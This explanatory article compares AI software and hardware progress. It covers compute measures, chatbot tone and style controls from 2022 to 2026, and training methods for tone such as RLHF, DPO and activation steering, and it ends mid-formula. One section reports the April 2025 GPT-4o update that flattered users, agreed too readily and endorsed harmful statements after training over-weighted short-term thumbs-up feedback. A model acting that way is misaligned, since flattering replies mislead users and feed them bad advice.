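# How fast AI software improves compared with hardware, and what could slow it

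## Hardware, spending and software as separate sources of progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude have improved for three reasons. Chip designers build processors that do more arithmetic for each dollar. AI companies buy more of those processors and run them for longer. Researchers find better ways to train and use models, so that the same amount of arithmetic produces a more capable system. People who study AI trends call these hardware progress, spending and software progress, and many also call the last one "algorithmic progress".

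The distinction matters for forecasts because each source has its own limits. Physics and factory output limit chips, capital and electricity limit spending, and software depends on ideas, data and experiments. People who expect AI to stall once companies can no longer afford larger data centres are assuming that software contributes little, while those who expect AI systems to speed up their own development by writing better training code are assuming that it contributes a lot.

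The common claim that AI software improves faster than hardware is hard to judge because people use "hardware" for several different quantities. The speed of a single chip, the computing power the whole industry buys and the computing power that goes into one new model have all grown, at rates ranging from about 1.4 to about 5 times a year.

### From text prediction to conversation

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes a huge body of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and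 many styles of writing. But it still only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question.

Post-training turns this base model into one that answers users. Developers train it on example conversations, then on judgements of which of two replies is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes pretraining as teaching a model to compress text, and reinforcement learning as building on that to teach it to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an agent. A chatbot's manners and its readiness to change tone on request also come largely from post-training.

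Both stages use computing power, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-2 took 2.3×10²¹ FLOP and training GPT-4 took 2.1×10²⁵, almost 10,000 times as much. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter for the guess and four for the correction.

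The same total follows from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak achieved × running time

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.12×10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so in 95 days at full speed the chips would have performed about 6.4×10²⁵ operations (FLOP). The estimate of 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training implies that they ran at about a third of their peak, with the rest lost to waiting for data and to communication between chips.

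Better hardware raises the peak speed of each chip or lowers its price. More spending pays for more chips and longer running times. Better software achieves more with the same number of operations, and includes improvements to the design of the network, the choice and cleaning of the text, the training recipe, and nearly everything in post-training. Code that lets chips run at half their peak speed instead of a third is also software in the everyday sense, but it appears in the statistics as more training compute because it increases the number of operations performed.

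### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Chips and dollars come with units and ideas do not, so researchers convert software progress into the computing power it saves. Suppose a new method, given 10²⁴ FLOP, produces a model that scores as well on some test as the old method's model does with 3×10²⁴. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3, because the old method would need three times the training compute to match it. In symbols, let P_old(C) and P_new(C) be the performance that each method reaches with training compute C. The compute-equivalent gain is the number g for which

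P_old(g × C) = P_new(C)

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, E = g × C. The new model in the example used 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, so its effective compute is 3×10²⁴ FLOP.

The gain g is measured against a particular old method, so a figure for effective compute is meaningless without a named baseline. It also depends on the test, since a change that helps greatly with mathematics may do nothing for conversation. It can depend on C as well, when a method helps more in large training runs than in small ones. If the old method cannot reach the new score with any amount of compute, g does not exist. This is a practical concern for post-training, which can add abilities that a base model lacks at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

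### Growth factors and doubling times

Some authors report growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year doubles every ln 2 / ln g years. A factor of 2.5 therefore means doubling every 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, so a seven-month doubling time is a yearly factor of about 3.3. The same reasoning applies to growth over several years. Josh You, an analyst at the research institute Epoch AI, told Transformer that making models a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year. If the hundredfold increase came every three years instead, capacity would need to grow about fivefold each year.

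The three sources of progress multiply. A company's training compute is the money it spends times the operations each dollar buys, and its effective compute is its training compute times the compute-equivalent gain from software. If, in a hypothetical year, chips become 1.4 times better per dollar, spending doubles and software becomes 3 times more efficient, training compute rises to 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times its previous level and effective compute to 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 times. Adding the percentage gains (40, 100 and 200) would give a factor of only 4.4.

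Counted in doublings, software supplied about 52% of the factor of 8.4, spending about 33% and chips about 16%. Chips contributed 0.49 doublings, spending 1.00 and software 1.58, for a total of 3.07, so software's share is 1.58 / 3.07. Counting in doublings means taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and so avoid double counting. Removing one source at a time does double count. The factor falls by two thirds, to 2.8, without software, by half without the extra spending and by 29% without the better chips, and these shares add up to well over 100%.

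The logarithmic shares divide progress among hardware, spending and software but don't show what caused it. A laboratory that doubles its spending may find better methods partly because it can afford more experiments, yet the gains from those methods would still count toward software's share.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Moore's law is the oldest measure of hardware progress. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years, a factor of 1.41 a year. For decades smaller transistors were also faster and needed less power, so the number of components was a fair proxy for speed. AI chips now gain much of their speed in other ways. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, gives transistor density less credit than circuits specialised for AI arithmetic and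 numbers stored in fewer bits.

Heffernan also writes that these chips have improved faster than Moore's law, but only some of the figures Heffernan cites support this. Epoch AI's long-run data for 16-bit arithmetic shows growth of 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years, which is slightly slower than the two years of Moore's law. The faster rates come from work by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson on Nvidia's data-centre chips alone, where speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit.

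Speed per chip leaves out price, so performance per dollar is a better measure of hardware progress in the sense used above. Epoch AI finds that it has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The researchers divided the total peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. They multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that switching to shorter numbers does not by itself count as an improvement.

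Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The pace looks steadier over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. It therefore delivers 37 times the performance per dollar, which is again growth of about 1.49 times a year over nine years.

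Even this measure reflects pricing as well as engineering. Epoch AI's prices for Nvidia chips include Nvidia's profit margin, while its prices for Google and Amazon chips are roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. If spending shifted from Nvidia to Google, the average would therefore rise even without any new invention. The performance figures are also theoretical peaks, and real training can fall far short of them, as the GPT-4 calculation above shows.

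### More chips and the money behind them

Total computing power sold grows both because chips improve and because more of them are sold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) puts this growth at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, measured quarter by quarter, down from a surge in 2023. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold. It also mentions hints of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that the data included no sales of Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), so the next estimates may look different.

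How much of this growth is better hardware? The quarterly spending in Epoch AI's price data adds up to about $39 billion for 2023, $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025. Together with the change in performance per dollar, that splits the growth in two:

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23 times | 1.91 times |
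| Computing power sold | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |

On a log scale, better chips supplied about 15% of the growth in total computing power in 2024 and about 57% in 2025. Using total computing power as the measure of hardware would therefore mean comparing software mostly with company budgets in 2024 and mostly with chip design in 2025.

The growth in OpenAI's computing power can be split in a similar way, because the company has disclosed its fleet's electrical capacity. That capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet's computing power, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, grew about 17-fold over the same two years. Since electrical capacity grew nine- or tenfold, computing power per watt grew about 1.7-fold, or some 30% a year. By this measure, better chips account for a fifth of the growth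 in OpenAI's computing power, and a larger fleet for the rest.

The industry could expand this fast partly because it could build on existing chip production. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories already made close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI designs, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The essay's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022 looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, which comes to roughly 200-fold growth by mid-2026.

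The total stock of AI computing power is easy to confuse with the amount added each year. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. When additions slow, the stock keeps growing at close to its earlier, faster pace for a while.

Spending has not paused in the same way. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter was $107.6 billion, up 110% in a year, Observer reports. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is increasing its spending on compute fourfold a year and OpenAI threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of this money goes to higher prices. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing rentals of the older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Renting a given chip therefore became more expensive during a period when the chips on sale gave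 buyers more performance per dollar.

### Capacity for running agents

Chips are used to run finished models as well as to train them. Running a model is called inference, and a growing share of it goes to agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips for this work grew nearly twice as much as their raw computing power, which grew by a factor of 2.6.

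The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Epoch AI compared all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026, and estimated that their total computing power grew 4.6-fold, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each comes with a stored context of 262,000 tokens and adds about 1,000 new ones. Much of this work is fetching the stored context, so memory size, memory speed and the links between chips matter as well as arithmetic. On this index one GB300 equals eight H200s, the top chips of the previous generation, which is a far larger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic.

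The 4.6 figure reflects both more chips and better ones, and the improvement is specific to one kind of job. The figure is also a calculated potential, and when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here because the step from the GB300 to the coming Rubin platform is a gain of about 2.2 times per chip, compared with 8 times for the previous step.

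### Training compute per model

The compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly factor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites a yearly factor of 4 to 5 since 2010 for notable AI models of all kinds.

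Little of this growth in compute comes from better hardware. Heffernan reports Epoch AI's breakdown for frontier models since 2018, in which the number of chips per training run grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the length of runs by 1.5 and the speed of chips by 1.4. Together these give growth of 3.6 times a year, so they don't fully explain the newer trend of 5 times a year. Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in the breakdown, measured on a log scale. Epoch AI also finds that training costs have risen 3.5 times a year. If compute rises fivefold over the same period, compute per dollar grows about 1.4 times a year, similar to the growth in chip speed.

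Individual models can fall far from the trend. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, Transformer reports. You's explanation is that continuing the earlier trend would have required a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and serving customers. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, as IT之家 reports. A company's total computing power can therefore grow quickly even when the compute used to train each new model does not.

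| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | What grows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed of a chip | 1.36 times | 2.3 years | Better chips | Heffernan |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 1.7 years | Better chips, with some effect of prices | Epoch AI |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months | Better chips and more chips | You |
| Agent capacity of all chips sold | 4.6 times, in one year only | 5.5 months, if it continued | Better chips and more chips | Li |
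| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 5.2 months | Better chips, more chips and longer runs | Epoch AI |

Whether software appears to improve faster than hardware can depend on which row it is compared with. Measured in doublings per year, software that became three times more efficient every year, as in the invented example, would improve well over twice as fast as chip performance per dollar. It would improve slightly faster than the computing power sold each quarter grows, and clearly slower than the training compute of frontier models grows. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use test scores to estimate that software becomes six times more efficient every year, which would be faster than the growth in every row. Performance per dollar is the fairest comparison for software, because neither grows merely when a company spends more.

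## Tone and style controls in released chatbots, 2022 to 2026

The simplest place to look for software progress is the products people use. Tone and style are a convenient example because anyone can tell whether a reply is shorter, warmer or free of emojis, and because chatbot makers publish dated notes on many of the controls they add. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) go back to December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT was released.

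### Requests, saved instructions and writing samples

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, users could change its tone only by asking. They could request a formal letter or an explanation for a child, but they had to repeat the request in each new chat.

On July 20, 2023, OpenAI introduced custom instructions, a place to write preferences that apply to every later conversation. Subscribers to the paid Plus plan got them first, free users on August 9, and users in the European Union and the United Kingdom on August 21. Users still described the style they wanted in free text, so their control was no finer than before. OpenAI announced no new model with the feature. In January 2025 it reorganised the form around the traits ChatGPT should have, how it should talk and which rules it should follow. In July 2026 it raised the limit on most paid plans from 1,500 to 5,000 characters.

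Anthropic's Styles feature for Claude appeared on November 26, 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude gets custom style feature* (2024). Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* describes three presets (Formal, Concise and Explanatory) and an option to upload writing samples from which Claude would generate a custom style. This option helped people who knew how they wanted to sound but could not describe it. The Decoder's *Claude.ai can now adapt its writing style to yours* warned that the feature might be less reliable than the older technique of putting many examples into the prompt.

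### Presets and settings for single traits

OpenAI added four lasting personality presets to ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Users could keep the default or choose Cynic, Robot, Listener or Nerd. An earlier personality, the irreverent Monday, had been available only in April. A preset combines many traits, so someone who wanted Robot's brevity without its lack of emotion still had to explain that in words.

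When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, it expanded the list to eight options: Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid, Quirky, Cynical and Nerdy. The company also said the new models followed custom instructions and style preferences more reliably.

Separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists followed on December 19. Each can be set to more, less or default (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, 2025). The four settings allow 3⁴ = 81 combinations, or 648 with the eight presets, up from eight choices a month earlier. The settings don't specify exact amounts, so a user who wants exactly one emoji per reply has to ask for it in words.

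OpenAI released GPT-5.2 eight days before the December settings but did not tie the settings to that model. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, the settings probably extend custom instructions. If so, choosing "less warm" would just give the model another instruction to follow.

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's style through instructions alone. On January 22, 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Study mode, a tutoring feature released in July 2025, also ran on such instructions. OpenAI warned that study mode could behave inconsistently from one conversation to the next, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models after learning what worked best. Starting with instructions lets a company release a new style quickly and try to make it more consistent later through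 training.

### Does a change of style leave the content alone?

According to OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, a personality changes ChatGPT's style but not its capabilities or the safety rules it follows. It also does not affect everything ChatGPT writes. For example, a user who has selected Friendly and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs gets code without the chatty tone. Saved memories and instructions given during a conversation can weaken or override a personality.

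OpenAI makes a similar promise for its December 2025 settings. *Characteristics in ChatGPT* defines less warmth as a more neutral tone at the same length and completeness. This is close to what researchers call steerability, meaning how reliably a model's output changes in the requested way and by the requested amount, with nothing else changing.

OpenAI's own examples don't quite meet that standard, because the advice changes somewhat along with the tone. One sample question is whether a person could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket. The Efficient reply is that this is possible but limited, while the Candid reply is "not really". In the examples for warmth, the less warm reply about preparing for a job interview recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, and the warmer reply mentions neither. These are only illustrations, and a chatbot's replies to the same question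 can vary by chance, so they aren't evidence that warmth makes advice worse.

### Learning from a user's own mail and files

Writing Style, which OpenAI announced on September 7, 2026, lets users connect services such as Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and SharePoint so that ChatGPT can imitate their favourite phrases, sign-offs and habits of capitalisation, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Teaches ChatGPT To Write Like You* (2026). The feature is for paying users of ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. Previously, users had to type directions such as "a little softer" each time or supply old texts as samples, according to Mynavi News (2026).

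The control is also finer in that ChatGPT can learn how a user's style differs between messages and email, according to Phonandroid's *ChatGPT apprend à écrire comme vous*, which explains that people tend to write more casually in messages. A setup screen that a user posted three days before the announcement grouped the sources into messages, documents and email.

ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI has not explained exactly how Writing Style works. According to the setup screen, ChatGPT refers to examples from the connected apps. This suggests that the model consults a user's writing when it drafts, and that OpenAI does not train a separate model for each person. Writing Style launched four days after GPT-6 Astra, but neither ETV Bharat nor Mynavi News reports that the feature depends on the new model.

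### Voice

Controls for ChatGPT's speech developed separately from those for its text. When it began to speak in September 2023, users could choose from five voices. In June 2025 OpenAI gave paying users a version with subtler intonation, realistic pauses and more fitting expression of empathy and sarcasm, but warned that its tone and pitch might occasionally vary unexpectedly. In August, OpenAI let paying users instruct ChatGPT Voice to change the length, speed and tone of its replies. The four personalities released the same day did not apply to Voice.

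An update in January 2026 made Voice better at following instructions and fixed a bug that sometimes made it repeat a user's custom instructions. In July OpenAI moved Voice to GPT-Live-1, a model that can listen and speak at the same time, and in October GPT-Live-1.1 made its accents more natural. The July and October improvements came with new models, whereas several of the text controls were released without one.

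### The pace of the releases

The main steps for text were unevenly spaced:

| Date | Control | How finely users could set it | New model the same day | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | Requests in the chat | Any wording, for one conversation | First release | |
| July 20, 2023 | Custom instructions | Any wording, for all conversations | No | 232 |
| November 26, 2024 | Claude's Styles | Three presets, or a style made from samples | No | 495 |
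| August 7, 2025 | ChatGPT's personalities | Four presets and a default | GPT-5 | 254 |
| November 12, 2025 | Revised presets | Seven presets and a default | GPT-5.1 | 97 |
| December 19, 2025 | Settings for single traits | Three positions for each of four traits | No | 37 |
| September 7, 2026 | Writing Style | Imitation of the user's own writing | No | 262 |

The average interval between new controls is about 230 days, or seven and a half months. The gaps had shrunk from 495 days to 37 by December 2025, but the next control took almost nine months, much longer than the few weeks one might have predicted from that trend.

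The intervals also depend on what counts as a step. Without Claude's Styles, 749 days separate ChatGPT's custom instructions from its four personalities. Counting the new custom instructions form of January 2025 splits that gap into 547 and 202 days, though the models are the same either way.

A count of features is also a weak measure of how fast software improves because many features overlap, and a new menu may only make an old ability easier to find. For example, OpenAI tells users they can set ChatGPT's tone in a single chat, in their general settings, within a project or inside a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular purpose.

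Companies also remove controls. OpenAI dropped the Nerdy preset in March 2026 to simplify the options and improve the quality of replies. Anthropic announced in *Styles are moving to skills* that it was ending the styles menu and its Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets. It is converting users' custom styles into skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, but each converted style stays off until the user enables it. Anthropic says users can describe the same tone and format in ordinary instructions, so Claude keeps the underlying ability. Skills are harder to set up, however, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT wants to learn your writing style*.

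The makers' lists are also incomplete. OpenAI's release notes do not mention Writing Style, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) do not mention the end of Styles. Press reports do not always supply the missing information. Digital Trends wrote that Anthropic had already merged Styles into skills, but ETV Bharat described Styles as a current feature on September 8, 2026.

### Flattery, coldness and the em dash

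On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT with what it called subtle changes to the way the model responded. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it even endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI restored an earlier version four days after announcing the update.

OpenAI trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of its explanation posted on the company's forum, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A flattering reply can please a user at the time and still be bad advice. More computing power would not have corrected this, because the training signal rewarded the wrong behaviour.

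OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. It released the four personalities 100 days after the rollback.

GPT-5, released on the same day as those personalities, drew the opposite complaint, that it was too reserved and professional. On August 12 OpenAI restored GPT-4o to the menu for all paying users, and three days later it made GPT-5 warmer with small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, but the company called warmth without sycophancy an ongoing research challenge. Engadget thought the outcry probably led to the December settings, and reported that some users disliked the tone of GPT-5.2 as well. General capability is a poor guide to progress in tone, since some users still preferred talking to GPT-5's predecessor even though OpenAI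 had presented GPT-5 as its next flagship.

Old faults can also return with new models. In March 2025, early testers of a GPT-4o update noticed fewer emojis and less nested formatting. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a similar change for GPT-5.5 Instant, with fewer gratuitous emojis and less excess formatting. Developers may have to correct some habits again in each generation.

Em dashes were harder to control. Many readers saw frequent em dashes as a sign of machine-written text, and users asked ChatGPT to avoid them. This is among the simplest style requests, since it concerns a single character and anyone can check the result. Custom instructions, introduced in July 2023, let users make the request permanent, but ChatGPT often kept using the dash. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT finally followed the instruction when users included it in their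 custom instructions.

Users waited nearly 28 months between the arrival of custom instructions and Altman's announcement, but OpenAI may have spent much less time working on the problem. Altman also gave no failure rate, so it is unclear whether the model had stopped ignoring instructions or only ignored them less often.

### From release dates to a rate of progress

Product records show when a tone or style control reached users, and often on which plans and in which countries. These dates alone can't give a rate of software progress. Calculating a compute-equivalent gain would also require each model's training compute and a score for how well it follows style requests. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.1 followed preferences "more reliably" includes neither, and measuring reliability requires testing the same requests repeatedly.

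The records also don't show what caused many of the improvements. OpenAI attributed the more conversational tone of January 2026 to a new system prompt, but it did not say how it had made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025. More training, different feedback or a rewritten prompt could each have produced a similar change, at very different costs.

The larger limit on custom instructions is also hard to attribute to either hardware or software progress. A model has to process saved instructions along with the user's message, so longer ones need more computing power. OpenAI may have raised the limit because chips had become cheaper to use (hardware progress), because its models handled long instructions better (software progress), or because paying customers wanted the space (a business decision).

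## How tone control is built and how much computing it needs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and controlling its tone means changing those probabilities. The model turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's activations, partly using information from earlier tokens. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the program picks one token, and the process repeats.

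Developers can control a model's tone at several points. An instruction changes the input text, post-training changes the model's parameters, and activation steering changes the activations while the model runs.

Suppose a shop's chatbot drafts this email: "Your refund of $40 has been issued. Allow five to seven days." The shop wants a warmer version with the same amount and waiting time.

### Instructions in the prompt

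The simplest method is to add a line to the system prompt, such as "Be warm and friendly, but never change amounts or dates." The word "warm" influences the activations of every later token, which makes openings like "Thank you for your patience" more probable. The shop can also paste in a few warm emails as examples, which is called few-shot prompting. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so deleting the added text restores the old tone.

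Tone instructions require more computing because they give the model more text to process. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so if the customer's message and the reply come to 450 tokens, the email takes about 6.3×10¹² operations. A 50-token instruction adds 11%. Instructions at ChatGPT's current limit of 5,000 characters are roughly 1,250 tokens and would almost quadruple the work, unless the provider stores the processed instructions and reuses them.

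Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* that users can describe a persona in a system prompt but can't adjust how strongly it affects the model's responses. Post-training gives models a strong tendency to sound articulate and helpful, which can override the instruction. In one of their examples, a model playing a six-year-old gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius.

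### Post-training on examples and preferences

The shop could instead train the model to write warmly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first had them write good replies. Training the model on these examples, called supervised fine-tuning, made similar replies more probable. For the shop, the examples would be warm and accurate refund emails.

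Next, the model wrote between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r. It learns to predict people's choices with this formula:

probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the warm email scores 2 and the curt one scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the warm one is 73%. In the last step, the researchers used these scores to train the model with reinforcement learning. A penalty kept the model close to its fine-tuned version, so that it could not get high scores by producing strange text.

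Newer recipes, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), are simpler. DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt eleven personas, such as sarcastic, poetic and loving. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. The preferred replies came from another model, GLM 4.5 Air, which answered prompts with a persona's statements in its system prompt. The rejected replies came from the model in training, which answered the same prompts without the statements.

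The tuned model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too. They changed only small sets of added parameters, known as LoRA adapters. They then ranked about 150 traits by each model's tendency to express them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87, so the same written description produced much the same persona in different models. The personas were also harder to break than those created with system prompts or activation steering.

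### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering leaves both the instructions and the parameters alone. The shop would collect pairs of emails with the same facts, one warm and one neutral, run them through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. Subtracting the neutral activations from the warm ones largely cancels what the two emails share and leaves the difference in tone. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, give the formula for a common version, contrastive activation addition (CAA):

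v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Here N is the number of pairs, h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the activations for the warm and neutral texts in pair i, and v is the steering vector. While the model writes, a program replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. In a toy model with only two activations, suppose the activations average (3, 5) for the warm emails and (1, 5) for the neutral ones. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). With α = 0.5, activations of (1, 4) become (2, 4). A negative α would make the email colder, and a very large α makes the text incoherent.

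In principle, this lets the shop adjust how strong the tone is, which it can't do with a prompt. But it requires access to the model's internal activations, which someone using ChatGPT through its website does not have.

### InstructGPT: a small tuned model against a large untuned one

InstructGPT is the classic evidence that post-training can outweigh size. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, raters compared replies to prompts written mainly by OpenAI's customers. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the tuned one 85% of the time. The share fell to 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples. The researchers chose that prompt from the best that two of them could find in an hour each.

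The tuned models also more often followed explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. They did worse when one request contained several limits.

Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1×10²³ FLOP. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a full day. Fine-tuning the model on the contractors' examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% of the pretraining compute, and training the reinforcement-learning version took 60, or 1.6%.

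If the two sizes of GPT-3 processed the same amount of text, the smaller model needed about 135 times less pretraining compute, so the compute-equivalent gain on this test would be at least 135. However, the reward model used to train the smaller model had 6 billion parameters, and counting its pretraining as well lowers the ratio to about 24.

Even 24 is not a yearly rate of progress. GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so teaching it to answer requests was a large improvement that developers could make only once. The raters also judged whole replies, not just their tone.

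### LIMA and the claim that tuning mainly teaches style

A year later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how little tuning a model needs. The team trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and replies, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. The prompts covered many subjects, but the replies shared the style of a helpful assistant. Fifteen passes through the data would take about 4.4×10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/70,000 of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

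Crowd workers then compared the models' replies to 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model tuned from the same LLaMA network on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while tuning teaches it which style and format to use.

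Later work supports the part about style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned models on increasing numbers of maths and reasoning questions and classified the models' mistakes. Improvements in style and format levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands, so post-training did more than change the style.

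The same researchers found a weakness in LIMA's evidence. They tuned one Llama 3 model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of school maths problems in a test set, and the maths version solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time. A judge can reward a pleasant style even when the answer is wrong, so preference scores alone can't show that tuning has preserved or improved a model's abilities.

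Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated the hypothesis in terms of information. They define the complexity of a task T, for a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program P that reaches a target score δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

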